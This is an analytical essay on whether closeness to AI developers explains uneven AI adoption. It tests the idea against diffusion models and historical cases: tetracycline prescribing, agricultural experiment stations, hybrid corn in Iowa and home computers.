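# Social proximity to AI developers and the uneven adoption of AI

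## The claim that closeness to AI developers speeds adoption, and how to test it

Artificial intelligence (AI) spreads unevenly. Some programmers, firms and cities use it every day, while others who could buy the same products at the same price rarely use them. Social scientists call the spread of a new product or practice through a population diffusion, and since at least the 1940s they have studied the diffusion of seeds, drugs, telephones and computers. One recurring explanation is that people adopt something new sooner when they know others who understand it. Applied to AI, this explanation implies that people who know, work with or follow the developers of AI systems hear about the systems earlier and learn to use them better. Economists often class AI as a general-purpose technology, meaning one that most of the economy can use, that keeps improving and that leads to further inventions,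 as electricity and the computer did. Adopting such a technology early could therefore lead to a lasting income advantage.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gave a version of this explanation for computer programming in August 2025 on Cheeky Pint, a podcast hosted by Stripe co-founder John Collison. Coding had grown faster than any other use of Anthropic's Claude models. Amodei granted that the models were good at coding and that the company had concentrated on it, but he attributed most of the growth to the customers. Programmers, he said, are "very socially and technically adjacent to the folks who develop AI models", and they also like new tools. He said that banks and insurers could gain a great deal even from models already on sale, and that their chief executives often know this, but that an organisation of 10,000 or 100,000 people has settled ways of working and takes time to change.

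The claim that closeness to AI developers speeds adoption combines two claims, one about social ties and one about technical familiarity, and either could be true without the other. A programmer may be socially close to AI developers through a former classmate or people she follows online. She may also be technically close without knowing any of them, because she already works at a command line and can easily pick up an AI tool that runs there.

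Amodei drew the contrast again in February 2026, in Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He said that developers "who are on Twitter all the time" and young start-ups adopt products such as Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, many months before a large enterprise that sells food. This time he gave mostly administrative reasons. The enterprise's lawyers must approve the tool, its security and compliance staff must clear it, and somebody must set up everyone's accounts. Its leaders, who are further from the AI industry, must be convinced that the expense makes sense and then persuade the managers two levels down. A friend at Anthropic might help with that last step but would do little for the others.

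Amodei also sells the product. He told Patel that Anthropic does everything it can to promote Claude Code, and a vendor has an obvious interest in believing that slow customers are merely late. Patel called talk of diffusion "cope", an excuse for work that the models cannot yet do. He argued that companies already hire people at great trouble and expense, whereas a model can read a firm's files in minutes, so firms would find a way to take it on if it were as useful as an employee. Amodei answered that the delays are real, and that developers in large firms lag behind those in start-ups although both can install the tool equally easily. This comparison is useful because it holds occupation fixed, but he gave no figures for it and said nothing about who knows whom. His explanation is therefore a hypothesis, though one informed by seeing Anthropic's orders.

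The hypothesis matters outside marketing mainly because Amodei connects uneven adoption with a much larger fear. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, he described a "nightmare" in which about 10 million people, 7 million of them in Silicon Valley, "decouple" from everyone else and enjoy growth of as much as 50%, according to Axios' *Trump, AI at Davos* (2026). In an apparently machine-made transcript of the session, reproduced in Chiang's *Read With Me*, the remark answers a question about people left behind. It follows his observation that start-ups adopt quickly and traditional enterprises slowly, and that some American states move well ahead of others. *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei's essay on the risks of powerful AI, explains how uneven adoption could lead to this separation. Where old firms are slow, start-ups may displace them, and wealth may then gather in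 a Silicon Valley that "becomes its own economy". Besides a social head start, this would require the start-ups to be in Silicon Valley, keep the gains there, and stay ahead long enough to win the incumbents' customers. The same essay argues that slow diffusion will only provide a delay, because enterprises are adopting AI much faster than any earlier technology. A short lag would leave less room for a separate economy to form, at least by this route.

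### Developer ties and peer exposure

"Closeness" can mean developer ties or peer exposure. Developer ties are personal, professional or online links to the people who build a technology. Peer exposure is the share of a person's contacts who already use it, whether or not any of them builds it. A programmer whose whole team uses a coding agent has complete peer exposure at work but may have no developer ties. A nurse married to an engineer at an AI company has a strong developer tie, but she may be the only person on her ward who has used a chatbot.

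The same notation serves for both. Let w_ij be the weight of contact j among all the contacts of person i, with the weights adding up to one. Let y_j equal 1 if j already used the technology in the previous period, and d_j equal 1 if j helps to build it. Then

peer exposure of i = Σ_j w_ij y_j

developer ties of i = Σ_j w_ij d_j

The two sums usually rise together because people who build AI also use it, and so do many of their friends. If a study measures only one sum, its estimate of that sum's effect will include some of the other's.

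*Medical Innovation Revisited* (Van den Bulte and Lilien, 2001) distinguishes several ways in which earlier adopters may draw in later ones. They can pass on information, make abstainers uncomfortable, or make rivals afraid of losing ground. For some products, such as the telephone, each new adopter also makes the product more useful to others. These are all forms of social contagion, in which a person adopts because their contacts have. For AI, a useful question is what a developer can supply that an ordinary user cannot.

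Anyone who follows AI news soon hears about a new tool, without needing to know a developer or another user. Amodei told Collison that two hours after the release of Claude Code, somebody had already tried thousands of things with it and people on Twitter had formed an opinion. Know-how spreads less easily, and a fellow user may teach it better than a developer. A developer knows where the model fails and what the next version will do, while a colleague in the claims department knows which claims forms it can handle. People might trust the developer more for knowing more, or the colleague more for having nothing to sell. Pressure to adopt comes almost entirely from peers, rivals and bosses. Only developers can give early access to their unreleased models.

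AI developers also learn from the people close to them. Amodei told Patel that Claude Code began as a tool for Anthropic's own staff, and that the company decided to sell it after seeing its programmers adopt it. Those programmers were similar enough to outside customers to serve as a trial market. Developers who build for themselves tend to build things that suit people like them. Programmers might then adopt AI early because the product fits their work, even if none of them has ever had a useful conversation with an AI developer.

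### Explanations that need no social influence

That last possibility is part of the oldest alternative to the social explanation, which is that early adopters have more to gain. Patel argued that software has an advantage few other kinds of work share, because the codebase records much of what a new employee would otherwise spend months learning. Amodei is most confident about AI on tasks with checkable results, and programs can be checked with tests. If AI helps programmers more than it helps lawyers or food wholesalers, programmers should adopt it earlier, regardless of who their friends are.

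Income is a second rival explanation. Rich people and rich firms can pay for subscriptions and heavy use, and can afford failed experiments. They are also more likely to be near AI companies.

Another factor is complementary investment, which is the training, software, data and reorganisation that a firm needs before a technology pays. Amodei's food seller, with its lawyers and security reviews, is an example. Large firms differ from start-ups in this respect even when their programmers went to the same universities.

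Unequal access is harder to classify because it may or may not result from ties to developers. A government may block a service, a developer may not sell it in some countries, an employer may forbid it, or a weak internet connection may make it useless. These barriers have nothing to do with whom a person knows. But if a company offers a new model first to people its staff know, developer ties cause the unequal access. To classify a restriction, researchers need to find out what lets a person get past it.

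These explanations are compatible, and in the places that attract the most attention they all apply at once. San Francisco has the developers, the programmers, the money, the young firms and the early releases, so studying it alone can tell us little about which of them matters.

### Two models of adoption, one curve

Plotted over time, the share of people who have adopted a successful technology usually traces an S, slow at first, then steep, then flat. Researchers have often read the S as a sign of contagion. The standard contagion model does produce it. Let x be the share of a population that has already adopted. Then

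dx/dt = (p + qx)(1 − x)

The last factor, 1 − x, is the share still to adopt. Each of these people adopts at a rate with two parts: p stands for outside influences such as advertising and news, and qx for the influence of existing adopters, which grows with their number. Marketing researchers call this the Bass model, after Frank Bass, who published it in 1969. Starting from nobody, its solution is

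x(t) = (1 − e^(−(p+q)t)) / (1 + (q/p) e^(−(p+q)t))

When q is larger than p, adoption follows an S-curve that is steepest at x = 1/2 − p/(2q), a little below half the population. When q is zero, adoption is fastest at the start and slows from then on.

The other model leaves out influence altogether. Person i would gain a benefit b_i from the technology and adopts as soon as b_i is at least as large as the cost c(t), which covers the price and the trouble of learning. Cost falls over time, so people with smaller and smaller benefits come in. If F(c) is the share of people whose benefit lies below c, then

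x(t) = 1 − F(c(t))

Suppose that benefits follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and that cost starts at c₀ and falls by k every year. If people adopt once their benefit exceeds the cost, the share who have adopted by year t is x(t) = Φ((μ − c₀ + kt)/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This produces an S-curve even though the model includes no communication between people. Van den Bulte and Lilien cite this case, a steadily falling price and normally distributed willingness to pay, to argue against inferring contagion from the curve.

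This example uses invented numbers to show how similar the two models' results can be. The contagion model has p = 0.01 and q = 0.5 a year. In the cost model, the mean benefit is $100 a month with a standard deviation of $32, and the cost starts at $178 a month and falls by $10 every year.

| Years since launch | Adopters, contagion model | Adopters, falling-cost model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3% | 1.7% |
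| 3 | 6.6% | 6.7% |
| 5 | 18.8% | 19.1% |
| 7 | 40.4% | 40.1% |
| 10 | 76.2% | 75.4% |
| 14 | 96.1% | 97.4% |

The curves are always less than 1.5 percentage points apart, which is smaller than the error of most surveys. But the models have different outcomes if a randomly chosen 5% of the population is given the technology free. In the contagion model, everyone else then adopts faster because x has risen, whereas in the cost model the giveaway doesn't affect anyone else's adoption.

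One complication is that a technology's cost may fall, or its usefulness rise, because others have adopted it. Rental shops opened because people had bought video recorders, and the shops made a recorder worth having even for people who knew no other owner. Earlier adopters matter in such cases, but their effect comes through the market and benefits strangers as much as friends.

### Why connected people adopt together

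Data on individuals and their contacts are better evidence than adoption curves. But a finding that people with AI-using friends use AI themselves is only weak evidence that they picked it up from those friends. Homophily, the tendency of similar people to be connected, would produce the same finding. For example, programmers tend to know other programmers, and if coding agents suit their work, a group of friends will adopt them at about the same time without discussing them.

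A common cause can lead people to adopt AI at the same time even if they are not alike. Van den Bulte and Lilien repeat an example from the sociologist Max Weber: pedestrians who open their umbrellas at the start of a shower are responding to the rain, not copying each other. For AI, the common cause might be a price cut, a much better model or a licence that an employer buys for the whole office.

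The economist Charles Manski gave a further difficulty its name, the reflection problem, in 1993. A mirror image moves with the person in front of it, and an observer who saw only the two movements could not say which caused the other. Something similar happens when a researcher tries to explain a person's behaviour by the average behaviour of a group to which that person belongs. Take a programmer's use of AI, y, and write

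y = α + βm + γz̄ + δz

where m is the average use in her team, z measures how well her own tasks suit AI, and z̄ is the team's average of z. Peer influence is β. The term γ takes in whatever else comes with belonging to a team whose work suits AI, for instance a manager who buys better tools. Now average the equation over the team and solve for m:

m = (α + (γ + δ)z̄) / (1 − β)

The team's average use is fully determined by its average task, so it adds no information. Substituting m into the first equation gives (γ + βδ)/(1 − β) as the coefficient on z̄ that a researcher can estimate. If this coefficient and δ are both 0.5, strong peer influence (β = 0.5, γ = 0) and no peer influence (β = 0, γ = 0.5) fit the data equally well.

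Timing can partly separate cause from effect. If a colleague's AI use last month predicts a person's use this month, the person's use this month cannot have caused the colleague's earlier use. But a third factor that grew over both months might have caused both.

### The doctors and the antibiotic

For decades, one of the most cited demonstrations of contagion had this flaw. In *Medical Innovation* (1966), James Coleman, Elihu Katz and Herbert Menzel tracked the spread of the antibiotic tetracycline through four small Illinois cities in the mid-1950s. Interviewers asked 228 physicians to name up to three colleagues whose advice they sought and up to three with whom they discussed their practice. Prescription records showed when each of 125 general practitioners first used the drug. Doctors seemed to follow their colleagues, and later researchers used the data to test theories of influence.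 Burt (1987), in *Social Contagion and Innovation*, reanalysed the data to determine whether the contagion came from conversation between colleagues or imitation among doctors in equivalent positions.

Van den Bulte and Lilien asked whether there had been any contagion, and began by looking at the drug itself. Tetracycline was the newest member of a familiar family of antibiotics. It had fewer side effects than its relatives and cost the same, and a doctor could soon see whether it had worked, so few doctors would have needed a colleague's reassurance. They also had plenty of news about it. Lederle, which launched the first version in November 1953, had budgeted for 105 mailings to every physician in the United States in the first year, and its salesmen called on doctors everywhere. Among adopters who said where the original influence had come from, 57% credited the salesmen and 7% credited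 their colleagues.

The two researchers counted advertising pages for tetracycline in three medical magazines. They used the counts to build two running totals of advertising, one for Lederle and one for its competitors, and assumed that the effect of past advertising faded by a quarter each month. They then estimated, for 121 doctors over 17 months, the odds that a doctor who had not yet prescribed the drug would begin. When the model left out advertising, all four of their measures of exposure to colleagues had a significant effect, and a doctor with maximum exposure had two to three times the odds of one with none. When they added advertising, none of the four was significant and two of the estimates turned negative, while Lederle's advertising had an effect in every version.

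The evidence for contagion weakened once advertising was included, but the common claim that it vanished is slightly too strong. The advertising stock is the same for every doctor in a given month, so it could also capture the effect of anything else that grew over the period. Its correlation with the four exposure measures runs from 0.68 to 0.80. One of the four kept a positive estimate, a little under half its former size but too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The firmer result is that in any one month, doctors with more colleagues who had adopted were not detectably more likely to adopt, which two earlier reanalyses had also found. Van den Bulte and Lilien concede that a model combining hearing about a drug with judging it might miss some influence at the judging stage. The original interviews hint at such influence. Asked for their last source of information before adopting, 28%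 of doctors named colleagues, more than any other source, and only 5% named salesmen.

They also found that doctors whom many colleagues named as advisers had seemed to adopt early because of their standing, but standing made no difference once the model accounted for how many medical journals a doctor received. Well-connected people tended to read more. Likewise, an AI enthusiast who follows AI developers online or has friends at AI companies may be someone who would have found the tools anyway.

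Ten years later, Van den Bulte did find contagion, in a study of a very different drug. *Opinion Leadership and Social Contagion in New Product Diffusion* (Iyengar, Van den Bulte and Valente, 2011) examined a treatment for a chronic viral infection that can damage internal organs and kill. The drug's benefits take a long time to show, and an editorial in a leading journal advised restraint until more was known. The researchers had records of sales calls on each doctor, whereas the tetracycline study had data only on national advertising. They still found contagion between connected doctors after controlling for marketing and for any change that affected the whole market. Colleagues who prescribed the drug heavily had more influence than those who had merely tried it. *The Role of Targeted Communication and Contagion in Product Adoption*, on physicians in Manhattan, also found effects of both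 marketing and contagion, and estimated the social multiplier of marketing at about 11%. It used geographic proximity between doctors, which is a looser measure than asking them whom they consult.

The contrast between the two drugs suggests where social influence should matter most in AI adoption. Trying a chatbot is like prescribing tetracycline, because it is cheap, fairly familiar and quick to show results. Having an agent work on a company's accounts is more like prescribing the second drug, since mistakes are costly and the benefit may take a year to judge. Contacts should therefore matter more for the depth of AI use (how much people or firms use it, and for what) than for its breadth (how many use it at all). Marketing is a possible confounder. Anthropic concentrated on coding and promotes Claude Code wherever it can, so its sales staff may be responsible for some of the adoption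 that Amodei credits to proximity, much as Lederle's marketing was responsible for the Illinois doctors' prescriptions.

### What would count as a test

According to Iyengar and colleagues, an ideal study of influence in a market would examine a product that could plausibly spread by contagion. It would have data on who can influence whom, whether those contacts adopted the product, how much they went on to use it, and who leads opinion, and it would control for marketing. AI companies hold usage records but seldom know which of their customers are friends. Outside researchers may know about friendships but seldom have usage records, and many study places instead of individuals.

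The usual tool for that is the Social Connectedness Index, which economists built from Facebook data. For two places a and b it is

SCI_ab = (Facebook friendships between a and b) / (users in a × users in b)

Without the division, large places would look close to each other because of their size. Suppose an AI centre has a million users. A county with 100,000 users and 50,000 friendships with users in the centre scores 50,000 / (100,000 × 1,000,000), or 5 in 10 million. This is the chance that a random user in the county and a random user in the centre are friends. A county with 400,000 users and 80,000 such friendships has more friendships but scores only 2 in 10 million.

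The index measures friendship with a place, and most people in an AI centre do not build AI, so the index alone is a weak proxy for ties to developers. To approximate peer exposure, a researcher can average the rates of AI use in all other places, weighting each by its share of the county's friendships. Homophily is still a problem at the county level. A county may have many friendships with people in San Francisco because programmers moved between the two, in which case it would also have more programmers, more graduates and higher incomes.

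A correlation between a county's friendships with San Francisco and its AI use is at most the beginning of a test. It is stronger evidence if the friendships predate the technology and the correlation holds after controlling for occupation, income and education. A comparison with another rich, educated, software-heavy city that has no AI companies would help more. If friendships with that city predict AI use just as well, the developers are not the reason. Comparisons within one occupation and one employer, where everybody has the same licence and similar tasks, are better still, as with the Microsoft engineers whose use of coding agents researchers have followed. The best evidence comes from random assignment, such as a lottery that decides who receives training or who sits beside whom, which breaks the link between people's friends and their own inclinations. Even then, the study must measure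 both sums defined earlier, because only a difference in AI use between people with equal peer exposure but unequal developer ties would support the claim about closeness to developers in particular.

The rival explanations lead to different predictions. If adoption depends on how much people benefit from AI, social ties to developers should not predict use among people who do the same work. A price cut should narrow a gap caused by income, and general release should quickly narrow one caused by access. If the obstacle is complementary investment, a firm full of well-connected programmers will still adopt AI slowly when its data are disorganized. Amodei's remark about developers in large firms fits this last prediction at least as well as it fits his own.

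## American farms: experiment stations and hybrid corn

Researchers have measured the effects of agricultural experiment stations and hybrid seed corn over many decades, and the two cases separate closeness to developers from exposure to peers fairly well. A station's scientists develop new crops and methods, so the farms around it can show whether being near developers helps. The Iowa farmers who took up hybrid corn in the 1930s bought it from salesmen and saw it growing in their neighbours' fields, so their case is mainly about peer exposure. Neither case involves a general-purpose technology, because the stations are research institutes for farming and the seed is useful only to people who grow corn.

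### Farms near the scientists

The Morrill Act of 1862 gave American states federal land to endow colleges of agriculture and engineering. The Hatch Act of 1887 then gave each state $15,000 to set up an experiment station under its college. The states had already chosen the colleges' sites, so they could not place the stations wherever farms had recently begun to do well. Kantor and Whalley (2019), in *Research Proximity and Productivity*, used the stations' openings to estimate how much farms gained from being close to research. They found that closeness to a new station affected land productivity for about 20 years. The effect then declined and is largely absent today.

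A simple comparison of near and distant farms would mislead, because the counties near the colleges already had higher output and more valuable land in 1880. The researchers therefore used difference in differences, a method that compares changes instead of levels. In outline,

ln y_ct = α_c + τ_t + θ_t D_c + e_ct

Here y_ct is the productivity of county c in census year t, and D_c is the county's distance from the station. The term α_c captures permanent features of the county, such as its soil, and τ_t captures changes common to all counties, such as a fall in the price of wheat. With these accounted for, θ_t measures how much further behind the distant counties were in year t than before the stations opened. The error term e_ct covers everything else.

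*Private Gains from Public University Research* (Kantor and Whalley, 2012), an early draft marked very preliminary, estimates how distance from an experiment station affected crop productivity. It covers 862 counties outside the South and east of the continental divide, from 1870 to 1930. Being one standard deviation farther from the station lowered productivity by 2.5%, and this effect grew by between a quarter and a half from 1890 to 1910. Farmers near the stations did not invest noticeably more in equipment, fertiliser or land improvement. They did move land from one crop to another, which takes years and may explain why the advantage built up slowly. A 2.5% difference matters to a farmer's income, but it is much smaller than the 15% to 20% that hybrid seed later added to corn yields.

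Distance from a station could be a proxy for several things, including acquaintance with its scientists. A farmer near the station could more easily talk to its staff and watch them work. The staff spent so much time teaching that the federal Office of Experiment Stations complained they did too little original research, and some college presidents diverted station money to instruction. In the 1890s, then, a nearby farmer may have gained as much from the staff's advice as from their discoveries.

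Distance from a station could also reflect how well its crop varieties suited a farm's land, since a variety does best on land like that where it was bred. In the 2012 draft, Kantor and Whalley scored each county's soil and climate by the farm revenue they predicted, and distance still mattered after they adjusted for those scores. But two counties with the same score can grow different crops. *Do Local Conditions Determine the Direction of Science?*, a study of the same land-grant colleges, found that those in counties with unusual crops did more research on those crops, and that the resulting productivity gains spread less far. Farmers near such a college would have benefited from research on their crops even if they had never met a scientist.

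The draft also includes a rough test of social ties. The researchers identified the most common national origin in each county from the 1880 census, then compared counties using an existing measure of how long ago the populations of two countries had separated. Counties whose people were less closely related to those around the station had lower crop productivity, but physical distance still mattered. Shared ancestry is a poor proxy for friendship, since the German settlers of two counties might have had no acquaintances in common.

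Michael Andrews's *Local Effects of Land Grant Colleges on Agricultural Innovation and Output* found that the colleges greatly increased local innovation but did little for local farm output. Andrews studied the arrival of a college, whereas Kantor and Whalley studied the arrival of a station at an existing college, so both results could be right. His result is still a reason to treat the 2.5% figure as tentative. There is fairly good evidence that being near developers helped farmers for a time, but much weaker evidence that personal ties were the reason.

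### Salesmen and neighbours in two Iowa communities

To make hybrid corn, breeders first inbreed lines of corn for four or more years, which weakens the plants. They then cross unrelated lines, which restores the plants' vigour, and some of the crosses yield well above ordinary corn, which pollinates freely in the field. In 1918 Donald Jones, of the Connecticut experiment station, proposed a double cross that made it practical to produce the seed for sale. According to William L. Brown's history of hybrid corn, Henry A. Wallace of Iowa did more than anyone else to bring it to farmers, and much of the credit goes to steady editorial support in the magazine *Wallaces' Farmer*. The magazine's readers had a distant tie to a developer, much like that of a programmer who follows AI researchers online.

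*The Diffusion of Hybrid Seed Corn in Two Iowa Communities* (Ryan and Gross, 1943) is the best-known study of how the seed spread. According to Iowa State University's *Changing How We Understand Change*, Bryce Ryan, a sociologist at the university, designed the survey, and his assistant Neal Gross was assigned to interview 300 farmers in Scranton and Grand Junction. The results cover 259 of them. Rogers (2003) reports in *Diffusion of Innovations*, the standard textbook on the subject, that all but two adopted the seed between 1928 and 1941. The share of adopters rose from 10% in 1933 to 40% by 1936. Farmers usually began with about an acre and took three or four more years to decide to plant all their corn land with hybrids.

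Rogers puts the average delay between hearing of hybrid seed and trying it at about nine years, while González (1965), in *The Diffusion Process*, puts it at about six. The shorter figure fits the other dates better. The average farmer adopted in 1936 or 1937. Nine years earlier, hybrid corn was only just emerging from its experimental stage, which Ryan and Gross, in *Acceptance and diffusion of hybrid corn seed in two Iowa communities*, date to about 1927. With a six-year delay, the average farmer would have first heard of the seed in about 1930 or 1931. Either way, most of these farmers knew about hybrid corn for years before they planted any, so something other than lack of news held them back.

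The typical farmer first heard of hybrid seed from a salesman, but farmers most often said that neighbours had persuaded them to plant it. Salesmen mattered more to early adopters and neighbours more to late ones. The Illinois doctors who prescribed tetracycline gave a similar account, in which salesmen were the first source of information and colleagues were often the last. Part of the shift among farmers would have appeared even if neighbours had been equally persuasive throughout, because a farmer who adopted in 1930 had almost no neighbours who grew hybrids, while one who adopted in 1938 would have had dozens.

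Ryan and Gross concluded that success on a few farms gave the remaining farmers a new reason to try the seed. Rogers makes the stronger claim that the exchange of experience between farmers was central to the seed's spread, and that nobody could have stopped that spread after 1935. He also points out that Ryan and Gross surveyed every farmer in both communities but never asked which other farmers each man had learned from. Without those answers, nobody can calculate any farmer's peer exposure or check whether farmers with more adopting contacts adopted sooner. The study therefore records what farmers believed had influenced them, in some cases a decade after the event.

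It is also consistent with the rival explanations. The first farmers to plant hybrids had larger farms, higher incomes and more schooling than later adopters, and they made more trips to Des Moines, some 75 miles away. A larger farm gains more from better seed, and a richer farmer can better afford a failed trial. The trips might have brought useful contacts, or they might only show that these farmers had the money and leisure to travel.

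Some of the farmers who seemed to deliberate for six years may also have spent part of that time unable to buy the seed they wanted. Time's *Santa Claus's Corn*, an article from the period, reports that farmers grew practically no hybrid corn commercially until 1933 and that seed remained scarce for some time afterwards.

### Why Iowa came before Alabama

Ryan and Gross had asked why one Iowa farmer planted hybrids before another. The economist Zvi Griliches asked why Iowa planted them before Alabama. For each state and for smaller districts, Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, fitted a logistic curve to the share of corn land under hybrid seed:

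P(t) = K / (1 + e^(−(a + bt)))

K is the ceiling, the share at which adoption settles, and b is the slope, the speed of the climb. The constant a places the curve in time. Griliches replaced it with an origin, the date at which hybrids covered 10% of an area's corn land. Rearranging the equation gives ln(P/(K − P)) = a + bt, so the climb from 12% to 88% of the ceiling takes 4/b years. In the two Iowa communities, for example, the share of adopters rose from 10% to 40% in three years. With a ceiling of 100%, that implies a slope of about 0.6 and a climb of just under seven years.

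The curve grows at the rate dP/dt = bP(1 − P/K). When the ceiling K is 100%, this is the Bass model with the outside influence p set to zero. Griliches used the curve to reduce many years of data from each place to three numbers, then looked for what explained each one. He did not treat the curve's good fit as evidence of contagion.

*Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (Griliches, 1960) shows that the start of adoption in an area depended mainly on when somebody bred a hybrid suited to it. A hybrid that thrives in Iowa may fail in Georgia, which has a different season, insects and diseases, so breeders had to repeat the work region by region. Parts of Iowa and northern Illinois reached 10% adoption in 1936, and parts of Alabama and Georgia only after 1948. These dates closely match the years in which hybrids first clearly outyielded ordinary corn in local trials (rank correlation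 0.93). Southern farmers were slow to adopt largely because nobody offered them good seed until the mid-1940s.

Seed companies went first to the places where they could sell the most. Griliches found a rank correlation of 0.7 between the density of an area's corn acreage and how early companies entered it, which rose to 0.9 when he left out the Southeast. This fits poorly with a simple theory that places closest to the inventors adopt first. The crucial invention came from Connecticut, but the business began a thousand miles away in the center of the Corn Belt, because the customers were there.

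Local developers made a difference in some states. The Minnesota and Wisconsin stations started hybrid research early and did more of it than one would expect from their states' corn crops, which helped the seed spread north faster than south. The Texas and Louisiana stations were ahead of most others in the South. But these stations gave nearby farmers seed that worked on their land, and farmers could plant it just as easily without friends at the station.

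Griliches used profit to explain the slope. Hybrids outyielded ordinary corn by roughly 15% to 20% everywhere, so they added more bushels where yields were high. A 15% gain adds 7.5 bushels on an acre that yields 50, but 3 bushels on an acre that yields 20. Farmers accepted the seed fastest in high-yield areas, and the number of corn acres per farm helped predict the speed where yields alone did not. The same two measures explained much of the variation in the ceiling. By 1959 nearly all the corn land in most of the Corn Belt was planted with hybrids, while western Kansas, Nebraska and South Dakota had settled at between 30% and 60%, because hybrids were not profitable on their poorer, drier land.

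One weakness is that Griliches measured profitability by average yields from 1940 to 1949, when many farmers in the leading states had already switched to hybrids. Hybrids had therefore raised some of the yields he used to explain their spread. He acknowledged this but argued that it would hardly change the ranking of regions. That seems likely for Iowa and Alabama, since a 20% gain from hybrids could not explain why Iowa's yields were more than twice Alabama's, but it is less certain for regions with similar yields.

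### Profit, persuasion and drought

Griliches added a sociological variable, an index of farmers' living standards, but it did not explain why farmers accepted hybrids faster in some states than in others. He thought that such variables either differed too little between regions to matter or cancelled out over the long run, though he did not deny that they could determine which farmers adopted first. He also conceded that economic and sociological explanations were hard to separate, because poor corn land and poor people went together in most of the United States. His best evidence came from the western edge of the Corn Belt, where the land was bad for corn and farmers accepted hybrids slowly even though they were not especially poor.

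He weakened his case by predicting that wherever farmers seemed to pass up a profitable change, a closer look would show that it had not been so profitable. A defender of the profit explanation could answer almost any counterexample this way. Rogers calls diffusion fundamentally a social process, but the Iowa study he relies on has no data on who talked to whom.

The two accounts are easier to combine than either suggests, because profit affects how quickly farmers can learn. Griliches himself observed that farmers doubted the new corn, and that in an uncertain environment people need less time to notice a large difference than a small one. Suppose a farmer plants hybrid and ordinary corn side by side. On average the hybrid yields d bushels more per acre, but the difference varies from trial to trial with standard deviation v. After n independent trials the average difference has a standard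 error of v/√n. To be reasonably sure that the hybrid is better, the farmer might want the average to be at least two standard errors above zero, which requires

n ≥ 4v²/d²

If v is 10 bushels, a farmer needs about 7 trials where the hybrid adds 7.5 bushels and about 44 where it adds 3. With one trial a year, he would take seven years on the better land and most of his life on the poorer land. But seven farmers on the better land who shared their results could reach the same conclusion after one harvest, though in practice they would need longer because neighbours have the same weather. A study that compares regions will then find that profit matters, while one that compares farmers within a region may find that contacts matter. If this is right, neighbours are most useful where the benefit is real but hard to see, as with the doctors' slow-acting second drug.

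Both accounts assume that hybrids were plainly better, but in *Henry Agard Wallace, the Iowa Corn Yield Tests* (2008), the economic historian Richard Sutch argues that hybrid corn had no unambiguous economic advantage as late as 1936. He attributes early adoption to a sustained propaganda campaign by the US Department of Agriculture. Wallace, its secretary at the time, had founded the leading hybrid seed company, Pioneer Hi-Bred, and kept a financial interest in it. Sutch attributes later adoption to the droughts that began in 1934.

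Sutch's argument weakens the sociologists' account more than it weakens Griliches's. The number of adopters in the two Iowa communities took off between 1933 and 1936, when a drought and a federal campaign reached every farmer there at once. Neighbours who switched seed together may therefore have been responding to the drought rather than to each other. A national campaign doesn't easily explain why Iowa was some 12 years ahead of parts of Alabama, but the supply of suitable seed does. Still, if hybrids were not clearly a bargain in 1936, the first farmers to buy them were trusting the people who sold and promoted them. Developers would then have persuaded early adopters before there was much evidence to support their claims.

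### How the lead ended

Kantor and Whalley's figure of 20 years may be closer to when the stations' advantage peaked than to when it ended. In an earlier version of *Research Proximity and Productivity*, Kantor and Whalley (2014) followed counties from 1870 to 2000 and found that the effect peaked 20 years after a station opened and then declined. For a station that opened in 1888, the peak would fall in about 1908. Part of the rise may have come from extra research, since the Adams Act of 1906 doubled federal money for the stations and reserved the new funds for original science.

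Eight years later the Smith-Lever Act created a national system of agricultural extension, the public service that brings research to farmers. It paid for agents connected to the land-grant colleges, who lived among the farmers of a county and demonstrated better methods. The Department of Agriculture had already tried something similar in the South, under Seaman Knapp, to fight the boll weevil and establish rice growing. Before 1914 station scientists were expected both to make discoveries and to explain them. The new agents took over much of the explaining, so a farmer 200 miles from a station could now ask someone trained to answer. AI policy could copy this division of labour between research and explanation.

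In their 2012 draft, Kantor and Whalley estimated that extension largely undid the advantage of living near a station. By 2019 they also credited cars and telephones, which let farmers and distant experts reach each other. The effects of the three are hard to separate because they spread in the same decades, and extension agents went to nearly every farming county, so few counties without one remain for comparison. The South might have provided a test, since its federal programme began earlier, but the draft excludes southern states for that reason. Extension probably accounts for some of the change, though nobody can say how much. Even in the 1930s, some 20 years after the Smith-Lever Act, the typical farmer in the two Iowa communities learned of hybrid corn from a salesman.

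The lead in hybrid corn was shorter and ended differently. In Iowa, Ryan and Gross found that some farmers used the seed ten or more years before others, but nearly all of them were using it by the early 1940s. The gap between regions closed only as breeders produced seed for the places that had none. Part of that gap never closed on the dry western plains, because hybrids were not profitable there.

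An early lead in using a technology can have effects that last after everyone has adopted it. Griliches warned that companies supply new techniques to good areas first and that farmers there also accept them faster. The resulting lag elsewhere can by itself cause long-run differences in income between regions, he argued. Better communication would have removed only part of the lag in hybrid corn. Even if a county agent in Alabama had told farmers about hybrid corn in 1938, they would have had to wait until the mid-1940s for good seed.

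## Home computers, the internet and mobile phones

Social influence is easier to test with home computers, internet connections and mobile phones than with hybrid corn, because their availability varied much less from place to place. American companies sold them openly, and the same models worked in Iowa and in Alabama. If some people adopted them years before others, the reason was probably income, need, skill or contacts. Computers and the internet are also general-purpose technologies, unlike seed corn, so their effect on local wages is better evidence about whether early adopters of AI might get far ahead of everyone else.

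### First computers and the people who already had one

In *Evidence on Learning and Network Externalities in the Diffusion of Home Computers*, Goolsbee and Klenow (2002) used 1997 data on 110,000 American households to test whether computer ownership among other people affected a household's decision to buy its first computer. First purchases are the right ones to study because a family that already owns a computer can rely on its own experience. Goolsbee and Klenow measured exposure as the share of households in the area that owned a computer and, separately, as the share of a household's friends and family who did. The second measure is almost exactly peer exposure with every contact counted equally. After controlling for many individual characteristics, they found that households with more exposure of either kind were more likely to buy a first computer.

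A shop selling cheap computers, a large employer that trains its staff to use them or a good local school could lead many households in one town to buy computers at about the same time. Homophily, the tendency of similar people to group together, could have the same effect. Goolsbee and Klenow ran further tests and concluded that neither shared traits nor features of the area were likely to explain the pattern.

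The study's most useful evidence concerns which computer owners influenced others to buy. The influence seemed to come from experienced and intensive users. It was not connected with any particular type of software, but it did seem to depend on email and the internet. A cheap local shop should not produce this pattern on its own, because its prices would attract buyers regardless of how existing owners used their computers. A cheap local internet provider still could, because it would lead owners to spend more time online and give everyone else a better reason to buy.

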